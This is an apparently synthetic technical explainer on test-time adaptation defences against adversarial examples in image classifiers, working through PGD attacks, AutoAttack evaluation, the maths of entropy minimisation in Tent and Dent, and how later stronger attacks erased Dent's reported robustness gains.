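# Test-time adaptation as a defence against adversarial examples: entropy minimisation, weight updates and their computational cost

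## Adversarial examples and models that change during use

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph, and the altered copy looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers have worked on the problem in neural networks since about 2013, and most of their defences act during training. A smaller group changes the model or the image while the model is in use, usually with a few steps of gradient descent on each input or batch of inputs. These adaptive test-time defences use methods from test-time adaptation, a technique for keeping a model accurate when conditions such as weather or camera noise differ from those in its training data.

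### The attack and its budget

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$, stored as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, count an attack on an image with true label $y$ as successful when the attacker finds a perturbation $\delta$ such that

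$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the threat budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure that change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

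Most of the experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $d$ is 3,072. The common l-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. The common l2 budget is 0.5, which lets an attacker shift every value equally by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by up to 127. A perturbation that changes every value by eight levels has an l2 length of 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

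Ordinary networks fail well inside these limits. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a normally trained ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network. It classified 94.36% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49.09% under attacks with a budget of one level (1/255), to 4.86% with two levels, and to zero with four.

### How attackers search for a perturbation

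To find $\delta$, an attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. Softmax produces these probabilities by exponentiating each class score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is then 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

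Training lowers this loss by changing the weights. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, holds the weights still and raises the loss by changing the image. For an l-infinity budget each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which clips every value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original image and to the range from 0 to 1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, moves each value one step in the direction that raises the loss, clips, and repeats. (The procedure climbs the loss, despite its name.)

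Amini and colleagues used typical settings for one of their tests: a step of 1/255, 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. If a brighter red would raise the loss, the first step takes the earlier red value of 100 to 101, and if the sign of the gradient never changes, the value reaches 108 after eight steps. The ninth step would give 109, but the projection returns it to 108. The other 41 steps still matter because the best direction for one pixel can change as the others change. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one large step, so it needs much less computation, but it is also much weaker.

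PGD needs gradients, so it needs the model's weights. Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, makes the usual distinction between white-box attackers, who have full access to the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who typically see only its outputs. Researchers prefer white-box tests because a defence that depends on keeping its weights secret fails once they leak. For a defence that updates itself, white-box access also includes knowledge of the update.

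### What a measured robust accuracy means

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Nobody can try every perturbation in the budget, so a measured figure is the share on which a particular attack failed. If an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images, the other 600 may be robust, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that a better search would have found. The measured 60% is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a figure that is too high.

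Weak attacks have led to large overestimates of robustness. Croce and Hein re-tested dozens of published defences with a common set of attacks in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, and another's fell from 32.32% to 0.28%. The best-known model of the period, trained by Madry and colleagues in 2018, lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

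The set of attacks in that study, AutoAttack, became the usual benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks and attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic checks that the search has converged, and variety. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that sets its step size automatically. One raises the cross-entropy loss. The other steers the image towards a chosen wrong class, using a loss based on ratios of the gaps between scores, so that a model cannot weaken the attack just by scaling up its scores. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

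Even this is an upper bound, and it can mislead, as it did with MeanSparse. The method takes a model that is already robust and replaces each internal feature that is close to its average with the average. Within that range the operation's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow, a problem called gradient masking. Amini and colleagues acknowledged the masking, and found that on a small model the gain in robustness persisted under Square Attack and under an attack of their own design. Their large CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 73.71% for the unmodified model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, now lists it at 73.10%, below the unmodified model's figure, after an attack that replaced the flat operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

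For some networks, a verifier can also give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier is a program that proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction on a given image, and certified accuracy is the share of images for which the proof succeeds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that AutoAttack accuracy can never fall below certified accuracy. One five-layer network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and few users would accept that in exchange for this certainty.

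### Adversarial training and what it costs

A static defence is one whose parameters stay fixed after training, and adversarial training is the standard example. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each image that the attacker could produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

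In practice, adversarial training approximates the inner maximum with PGD. For each batch, it attacks the current model, often with ten steps, and then updates the weights on the attacked images. With ten steps, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. This extra computation is confined to training. A prediction from the trained model takes no more computation than one from an ordinary network of the same size, and this is the baseline against which any test-time defence has to be compared.

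Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues also trained their ResNet-18 adversarially, with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Under APGD at that budget, it classified 49.12% of test images correctly, while the normally trained version classified none correctly, but its clean accuracy was 84.59% instead of 94.36%. The protection is also weaker beyond the budget used in training. At 16/255, the same model classified only 11.97% correctly.

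Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss for 186 robust models from the RobustBench lists. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy averaged 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or similar architecture, and 12.01 points lower than that of the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the gap to matched architectures was 17.47 points. About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody has published the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks for some of the larger architectures. With only the exact matches, the gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

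The best static models do considerably better than the average. The top model on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a very large convolutional network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, that reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result that is not on the list. Its vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reaches 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A new defence therefore has to beat roughly 74 to 75% robust accuracy. Kai Wang's 2026 paper reports 76.4%, but for a classifier whose decision on one image depends on the other images in its batch, so it is not a static defence, and the figure comes from an attack protocol that Wang designed for it.

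These networks are large. Wu and colleagues count about 39 billion arithmetic operations per image for WideResNet-70-16, a smaller relative of the leaderboard's top model. Networks that would fit on a small device are further behind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 trained with fast adversarial training, which saves time by using attacks that need little computation. A network of about that size trained with 100 million synthetic images has reached 58.50% on RobustBench.

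Robust accuracy probably has a ceiling as well. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leaderboard's top model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they fitted curves to the gains from more data and larger networks and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated from a small test with people that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some perturbations within the budget change an image so that it no longer matches its original label.

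### Adaptation to natural shifts

Test-time adaptation was first developed to help models trained on clear photographs, which lose accuracy on noisy, blurred or foggy ones even when nobody is trying to fool them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Sun and colleagues, who updated a model during use from the unlabelled images it was receiving. Later methods differ in what they update, from a few normalisation parameters to all the weights, and in the objective they use in place of labels.

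A batch normalisation layer takes an internal feature of the network, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a scale and shift learned in training. Suppose a feature takes the values 3, 3, 7 and 7 on four images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. With a learned scale of 1.5 and shift of 0.5, they become −1, −1, 2 and 2, and the next layer was trained on numbers in that range.

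During normal use, the layer relies on a mean and standard deviation stored from training. If fog raises the feature by 4 on every image, to 7, 7, 11 and 11, the stored mean of 5 gives normalised values of 1, 1, 3 and 3, which the following layers rarely received during training. Recomputing the mean from the foggy batch, which requires no labels, gives 9 and returns the normalised values to −1, −1, 1 and 1. Real corruptions are less uniform, so many methods also adjust the scale and shift.

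For that they need an objective, and a popular one is prediction entropy, a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

The probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the softmax example have an entropy of 0.83. Three equal probabilities would give 1.10, the maximum for three classes, and complete certainty would give 0. If the scores double from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 0, the winning class stays the same, but its probability rises to 0.87 and the entropy drops to 0.44. The formula doesn't use the label $y$, so it works on unlabelled images, and its gradient shows how to change the parameters to make the prediction more confident.

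For natural corruptions, there is evidence that more confident predictions tend to be more accurate. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer et al., 2021), which made entropy the sole objective for adaptation during use, examined CIFAR-100 images under many types of corruption at five levels of severity. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. Stronger corruption raised both entropy and loss, with a rank correlation of 0.61.

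### From weather to attackers

An adversarial perturbation is also a shift between training and use, so methods that adapt to such shifts might also defend against attacks. In the conference slides for their 2022 paper, Croce and colleagues list two benefits they hoped for. First, a model that adapts might treat clean and attacked images differently and so keep its clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training applies a single compromise between clean and robust accuracy to every image. Second, the model might fit its response to the particular attack, which a fixed transformation such as cropping or blurring every image cannot do.

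Adaptation may also help by changing who moves last. An attacker facing a static model moves last and has unlimited time to search a function that will not change. Updating the model after the attacked image arrives gives the defence the last move. Wang and colleagues similarly described Dent, which extends their method to adversarial attacks, as setting defence gradients against attack gradients. The advantage depends on the attacker not knowing the update rule, since an attacker who knows it can search for an image that still fools the model after the update.

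There was also reason at the outset to doubt that entropy minimisation would work against adversarial examples. Unlike fog, a PGD perturbation depends on the model's weights, because the attacker uses them to compute a change that raises the loss. Croce and colleagues note that such perturbations can produce wrong predictions with high confidence. In the three-class example, an attacker who moves the scores from 4, 2, 0 to 2, 4, 0 leaves the entropy unchanged at 0.44. A gradient step that lowers the entropy will then tend to strengthen the wrong answer.

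### Changing the model or changing the input

Croce and colleagues sort adaptive defences into two families, model adaptation and input purification. In both, the defender chooses an auxiliary objective $A$ that needs no label and lowers it by iteration, most often gradient descent. What differs is the variable. Write $x'$ for the image that arrives, attacked or not, and $\eta$ for the step size. Model adaptation keeps the image and changes the parameters,

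$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta A(x'; \theta),$$

whereas input purification keeps the parameters and changes a working copy $z$ of the image, which starts out equal to $x'$:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \nabla_z A(z; \theta).$$

The classifier then predicts from $x'$ with its new parameters, or from the purified $z$ with its old ones. Entropy can serve as $A$ in either case. Purification methods often use something else, such as a second network trained to model natural images, so that descent makes the image more like a natural one. Model adaptation includes methods that keep the weights fixed and change the stored normalisation statistics or the activations, which are the intermediate values computed inside the network. Dent fits both categories, since it can update the model and the input together.

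Purifying an image affects only the prediction on that image, but a weight update carries over to the next input unless the defender restores the original weights. If the update is computed on a batch, one user's image can also affect the prediction on another's.

Croce and colleagues examined nine defences, of which seven changed the input (purification) and two changed the model. Some took a single gradient step and others as many as 40. Inference with the fastest defence took twice as long as with the underlying static model, and with the slowest it took 518 times as long.

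## Running an entropy-minimising defence step by step

Dent extends Tent, and both methods run the same loop. They take a batch of images, normalise the network's features, measure the entropy of the predictions, and adjust the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers to lower that entropy. Tent usually runs the loop once per batch and keeps the changes, while Dent runs it many times per batch and then discards them.

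### Tent

Wang and colleagues designed Tent for someone who has a trained model and unlabelled test images but no access to the training data. The model must output class probabilities, because Tent minimises their entropy, and it must be differentiable, because the updates use gradients. Most image classifiers meet both conditions. The steps below follow *tent.py*, the method's official code.

```
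Setup
  load the trained model
  freeze every weight except the scale and shift in each normalisation layer
  delete the stored means and variances
  save a copy of the model and of the optimiser's state

For each batch of test images
  if resets are on, restore the saved copies
  repeat for the chosen number of steps (default 1):
      run the model, normalising with this batch's means and variances
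      compute the entropy of each prediction and average over the batch
      compute the gradient of that average for every scale and shift
      let the optimiser change the scales and shifts
  return the class scores from the last run of the model
```

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues did not update the others because the weights are the only record of the training data that the user still has, and because tuning so many of them on a few unlabelled images is slow and unstable. In their experiments, updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model. Updating only the last layer could help at first, but results got worse with more steps.

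By default, Tent returns the scores it computed before the update, so each update first affects the next batch. Each batch therefore needs only one forward and one backward pass. The delay does little harm when the shift is fog, because the next batch is probably foggy too.

An attacked image may carry a perturbation unlike any other, so a defence has to adapt to the image before predicting its class. However, with resets on and the number of steps left at one, the official code restores the original weights, computes the scores, updates the scales and shifts, and returns the scores from before the update. The reset before the next batch then erases the update before it has affected any prediction. The code has computed a gradient, but its predictions are the same as from recomputing the batch statistics alone. With resets on and $k$ steps, the prediction reflects only $k-1$ updates. Running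 one more forward pass after the last update solves the problem.

A reset has to restore the optimiser's state as well as the weights, because many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and an attacked batch could influence the next one through these averages. The code uses PyTorch and puts the model in training mode, which switches on dropout in any network that has it. Dropout sets random activations to zero, so predictions vary from run to run unless the user switches it off separately.

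For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. For ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00025 with stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

The method worked well on natural shifts. At the highest severity of corruption on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of that improvement came from recomputing the means and variances, which reduced the error to 17.3% without any gradient step. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error was 59.5% without adaptation, 49.9% with recomputed statistics and 44.0% with Tent. The entropy step thus reduced the error further on both datasets, but by less than the new statistics did.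 In another test, a model trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%, probably because a model that is wrong most of the time mainly becomes more confident in its mistakes.

### Turning Tent into a defence

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, adapted this loop to adversarial attacks. They reasoned that an attacker tries to move an image across a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and that lowering entropy moves predictions away from such boundaries. Their defence comes in two versions, Dent and Dent+:

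```
For each batch of 128 images
  restore the trained scales and shifts, the starting blur and the optimiser
  repeat for the chosen number of steps (30 for Dent, 6 for Dent+):
      blur the images by the current amount (optional)
      run the model, with stored or newly estimated statistics
      compute the loss:
          Dent:   the average entropy
          Dent+:  the average entropy, minus the entropy of the
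                  batch's average prediction
      update the scales and shifts, and the amount of blur if there is any
  run the model once more with the final settings
  return the class scores
```

The reset makes each batch independent of earlier ones. The defence therefore can't drift over time, but it also can't accumulate weight updates over a long stream as Tent does, which is one reason it needs more steps.

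**Optimiser and learning rate.** Dent uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam scales each step so that its length is nearly independent of the size of the gradient. A parameter whose gradient stays constant moves by 0.001 per step, or 0.03 over the 30 steps. A scale parameter that starts at 1.5 would end up between about 1.47 and 1.53, so the defence makes only small changes, spread across the network. Dent+ uses AdaMod, a variant of Adam that limits unusually large steps, with a learning rate of 0.006. Wang and colleagues tuned these settings against PGD attacks. A different network would need new tuning, preferably against a stronger attack.

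In an ordinary network, all the images in a batch share the same scales and shifts. Dent keeps this arrangement, so each update is a compromise between 128 images. Dent+ gives every image its own scales and shifts, so each image can receive a correction that would be wrong for the others in the batch. The copies need little memory because these parameters are a small part of the model.

Separate parameters also remove a safeguard. When Wang and colleagues introduced Tent, they pointed out that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. They shared the parameters across a batch to prevent this, since a change then has to suit many images at once. Dent+ replaces this safeguard with an extra term in the loss.

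**The information-maximisation term.** Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, wrote out the Dent+ loss when they reproduced the defence. Dividing by the batch size $b$ and dropping a constant gives

$$L = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} H(p_i) \;-\; H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for image $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch. Minimising $L$ makes each prediction confident while keeping the batch as a whole spread over the classes. If the model is certain that all the images are cats, both terms are zero and so is the loss. If it is certain about every image and the images divide evenly among ten classes, the loss is $-\log 10$, or about −2.30, which is the lowest possible value. Plain entropy gives the same score of zero to both outcomes.

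The term suits a shuffled test set, where a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has about 13 from each class. It is much less suitable for a camera pointed at one object, because the correct average prediction is then concentrated on one class. The term also makes the images' updates depend on each other again. Each image in Dent+ has its own parameters, but their gradient depends on the model's predictions for the other 127 images.

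*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists many alternatives to plain entropy, including mutual-information maximisation, to which this loss belongs, and methods that update only on images whose entropy is already below a threshold.

Dent can also blur each input image with a Gaussian filter, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The filter's width is one more parameter that Dent adjusts by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.25. Blurring weakens a perturbation that pushes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, because the changes partly cancel, but it also removes detail that the classifier needs. Because the width is learned, it can differ between clean and attacked images. Wang and colleagues found that on clean images the filter narrowed until it left the picture almost unchanged. They used the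 blur only for ordinarily trained models and found it unnecessary for adversarially trained ones.

**Stored or new statistics.** Tent always replaces the stored means and variances, but a defence can keep them and still update the scales and shifts. Wang and colleagues compared these options on an adversarially trained 26-layer network. Under AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, the static network's accuracy was 43.8%. New statistics alone lowered it to 41.8%, updating only the scales and shifts raised it to 49.9%, and doing both raised it to 50.4%. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the static network reached 47.3%, and updating the scales and shifts gave 57.3% with the stored statistics but 53.0% with new ones. They suggested that adversarial training already produces good statistics for attacked images, and that estimates from one batch are noisier. Keeping the stored values is the safer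 default for adversarially trained models. Chen and colleagues updated only the scales and shifts in their reproduction of Dent+.

### What an entropy step does to the predicted class

To correct an image that the static model misclassifies, a defence must change which class has the highest score. The argument below about whether an entropy step can do this follows from the definition of entropy, not from experiments.

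Let $s_j$ be the model's score for class $j$, usually called a logit, and let $p$ be the probabilities that softmax computes from the scores. Raising one score raises the probability of its class and lowers the others in proportion to their size:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial s_j} = p_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - p_j).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[k=j]$ equals 1 when $k$ and $j$ are the same class and 0 otherwise. Applying the chain rule to $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ gives

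$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_j} = -\sum_k (\log p_k + 1)\,p_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j]-p_j) = -p_j\,(\log p_j + H).$$

The "+1" disappears because the probabilities always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero.

A prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.80. For the first class, $\log p$ is −0.36, so the gradient is $-0.7 \times (-0.36 + 0.80)$, or about −0.31. The other two gradients are 0.16 and 0.15. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size 1 adds 0.31 to the first score and subtracts 0.16 and 0.15 from the others. The probabilities become 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07, and the entropy drops to 0.65. If the first class is the attacker's choice, this step strengthens the attack by making that class more probable.

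The same thing happens for any prediction, as long as the step acts directly on the scores. Entropy is the average of $-\log p_k$, weighted by the probabilities. The top class has the smallest value of $-\log p_k$, which can't exceed the average, so $\log p_j + H$ is never negative for that class and its score never falls. For any class behind it, the score drops if $\log p_j + H$ is negative. If it is positive, the score rises, but by less than the top score, because both factors in $p_j(\log p_j + H)$ are smaller. Either way, the top class's lead grows. A small step can't change the top class, and neither can a large one if it acts directly on the scores.

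Dent doesn't change the scores directly, however. It changes parameters, and the scores follow. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters, with one row per class and one column per parameter. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta J^\top \nabla_s H$. To first order, which means for steps small enough that the network responds linearly, the scores change by

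$$\Delta s = -\eta\, K\, \nabla_s H, \qquad K = J J^\top .$$

The matrix $K$ describes how the classes share parameters. If $K$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, the step would have the same effect as one taken directly on the scores. In a real network, raising the score for "cat" usually also changes the score for "dog", so $K$ mixes their gradients.

#### Two classes and one image

With two classes, even this mixing can't change the answer. The two entries of the gradient are equal and opposite, $-g$ for the leading class and $g$ for the other, with $g \ge 0$. Writing $u = (1,-1)$, the lead of the top class changes by

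$$u^\top \Delta s = \eta\, g\, u^\top K u = \eta\, g\, \|J^\top u\|^2 \ge 0 ,$$

so it can't shrink. There is also a way to see this without matrices. The entropy of a two-class prediction depends only on the size of the lead and is highest when the lead is zero. To change the winner, the lead would have to pass through zero, and a series of small steps that each lower the entropy can't go over the maximum. A step large enough to break the linear approximation could jump across it, but only by accident.

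The result assumes plain gradient descent. Adam multiplies each parameter's step by a positive factor, so the argument still holds for the first step after a reset. Later steps also depend on Adam's averages of earlier gradients, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

#### How the top class can change

With more than two classes, a step that lowers entropy can also change the predicted class. Suppose the probabilities are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, with an entropy of 0.947, and the only adjustable parameter raises the second score and lowers the third by the same amount. Entropy falls when the unlikely third class loses probability, so gradient descent increases the parameter. A step of size 1 raises the second score and lowers the third by 0.17, which changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.47 and 0.08. Entropy drops to 0.916, and the second class becomes the most likely. Real networks have more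 than one parameter, but the example shows that this change requires a second class close behind the first and parameters that raise its score while lowering that of a third class.

When images in a batch share parameters, minimising their average entropy can flip the prediction for one of them. Suppose a model with two classes gives one image an 82% chance of being a cat and another a 55% chance of being a dog, and a shared parameter adds the same amount to both images' cat scores. Raising the parameter lowers the first image's entropy by more than it raises the second's, so the average falls and gradient descent continues in that direction. Once the parameter has risen by 0.25, the first image is at 85% cat and the second at 51% cat. The second prediction has flipped, even though minimising that image's entropy alone would have lowered the parameter.

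Replacing the stored means and variances, or blurring the image at the start, changes every feature in the network before the first gradient step. Neither change is small or related to entropy, so the derivation does not limit its effect on the top class.

*Extra terms in the loss.* With the information-maximisation term, the gradient for one image becomes, up to a factor of $1/b$,

$$-p_j\left(\log\frac{p_j}{\bar p_j} - \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{\bar p_k}\right).$$

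The update now depends on how a class's probability compares with its average in the batch. Suppose the model gives an image 55% for cat and 45% for dog, in a batch where the averages are 80% and 20%. Plain entropy descent would favour cat. The new loss favours dog, because 45% is more than twice dog's batch average. A step of size 1 raises the dog score by 0.29 and lowers the cat score by the same amount, which is enough to make dog the top class even with two classes and a step taken directly on the scores.

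None of these mechanisms uses the true label, so each can turn a right answer into a wrong one as easily as the reverse. To correct a wrong answer, the attacked image has to be close to the decision boundary, and something else, such as the network's structure or the other images in the batch, has to pull it back to the correct side. An attacker can make this less likely by continuing to push the image after it crosses the boundary, until the wrong class leads by a wide margin.

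### The results that made Dent known

Wang and colleagues added Dent to adversarially trained models from RobustBench, without retraining them, and ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Their strongest model at 8/255, from Carmon and colleagues (2019), was trained with extra unlabelled images. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% without Dent to 74.7% with Dent and 82.3% with Dent+.

Later attacks removed most of this gain. On a sample of 1,000 images, Chen and colleagues measured 80.1% accuracy for the same model with Dent+ when they applied AutoAttack to the defended model as before. Accuracy fell to 58.4% under attacks that aimed for high confidence in the wrong class, compared with 57.3% for the static model. The original figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how well the method protects a model.

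The 2021 paper reported similar gains for other models, including one that Wong and colleagues (2020) trained with a fast form of adversarial training and two that Ding and colleagues (2020) trained by adjusting the size of the attack to each image. At the l2 budget, the paper also used models by Rice and colleagues (2020) and Rony and colleagues (2019).

| Static model | Budget | Static (%) | Dent (%) | Dent+ (%) |
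|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 59.5 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| Wong and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2 | 52.3 | 71.8 |
| Ding and colleagues | l-infinity, 8/255 | 41.4 | 47.6 | 64.4 |
| Rice and colleagues | l2, 0.5 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 81.3 |
| Rony and colleagues | l2, 0.5 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 85.3 |
| Ding and colleagues | l2, 0.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 82.8 |

*Learning to Generalize in Dynamic Environments* (2022), the doctoral thesis of Dequan Wang, first author of both papers, added another model at 8/255. That model went from 54.4% to 61.2% with Dent and to 75.2% with Dent+.

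Even without the later attacks, there was reason to be cautious about these results. Dent+'s 82.3% is more than seven points above today's best static models, although Dent+ only adjusts the scales and shifts of an older model for six steps. The gains also varied widely between networks. When Wang and colleagues trained their own models and ran Dent for ten steps, the improvement on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.2 points (48.0% to 49.2%) to 8.0 points (48.0% to 56.0%). The smallest and largest gains came from the same training method on networks of different sizes.

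On ImageNet, adding Dent to a model by Wong and colleagues raised robust accuracy under a PGD attack at 4/255 by 14 points and clean accuracy by 23 points. The gain on clean images can't come from countering an attack, so the static model was probably running with poorly suited statistics or settings. At least part of the 14-point gain may have the same cause.

#### More steps

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of steps, again under AutoAttack at 8/255. With Dent, the Carmon model reached 68.3% after 20 steps, 74.7% after 30 and 76.1% after 40. At the same step counts, the Wong model reached 48.2%, 52.3% and 55.1%, and the Ding model 45.4%, 47.6% and 48.7%. Dent+ needed far fewer steps, raising the Ding model from 41.4% to 46.5% with one step, 57.7% with three and 64.4% with six.

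The later attacks suggest that running more steps made the defence harder for AutoAttack to break without making it much more robust, whereas the original interpretation was that users could get more robustness by using more computation. Users therefore can't choose the number of steps from these curves. They need to measure robustness again with an attack that takes the update into account.

#### Models without adversarial training

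The last set of experiments used an ordinarily trained network and a smaller budget of 1.5/255, less than a fifth of the usual one. Here Wang and colleagues added the parts of Dent one at a time:

| Blur | Update steps | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.6 | 8.8 |
| None | 1 | 95.6 | 15.0 |
| Fixed | 0 | 86.2 | 25.8 |
| Fixed | 1 | 86.3 | 27.5 |
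| Fixed | 10 | 86.3 | 37.6 |
| Learned | 10 | 92.5 | 45.4 |

The full defence raised accuracy under attack from 8.8% to 45.4%, but it lowered clean accuracy by about three points and took roughly 26 times as long to run as the static model. A fixed blur, which needs no adaptation, accounts for 17 of the 36.6 points gained. Ten steps of model updates added nearly 12 more. Learning the width of the blur added another eight and recovered most of the clean accuracy that the fixed blur had lost, which makes it the paper's most convincing case for adapting to each batch.

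Chen and colleagues re-tested Dent only on adversarially trained models, so their results don't show how much of the 45.4% would remain under a stronger attack. Even at face value, 45.4% is modest protection. The static Carmon model classifies 59.5% of inputs correctly under perturbations more than five times as large, using a single forward pass.

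## Checking the assumptions about confidence, batches and resets

An entropy-minimising defence assumes that confident predictions are mostly correct, that the images in a batch need similar corrections, that no image spoils the prediction for another, and that the updates do no lasting damage. All four assumptions usually hold for fog on a camera. An attacker can violate any of them, and some fail without an attacker. Operators rarely have labels for the images they process, so they can't measure accuracy and have to look for other signs that an assumption has failed.

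### Confident predictions that are wrong

The case for Tent rested on natural corruptions, where predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, made the same comparison for attacked images. On clean images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits), the error rate rose with entropy. On images attacked with PGD, the error rate was high even among the predictions with the lowest entropy. Across seven types of attack, they also found that those causing a higher loss tended to produce predictions with lower entropy, whereas under natural corruption loss and entropy had risen together.

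PGD produces confident errors because it keeps raising the loss after the predicted class has changed. Attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, such as DeepFool, stop near the decision boundary and leave the model less certain. Ma and colleagues found that above an entropy of about 0.6 the error rate rose with entropy again, probably because these predictions came from weaker attacks. Adversarial patches, which cover part of the image and must work on many images, did not produce the same confident errors. Low entropy therefore does not show that an input is safe, or reliably identify an attack.

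An operator who monitors only entropy would mistake a heavily attacked stream for a normal one. The operator can test for this in advance by attacking labelled images, sorting the predictions by entropy, and comparing the error rates. If the most confident predictions are wrong about as often as the others, minimising entropy will mostly reinforce the predictions the attacker caused.

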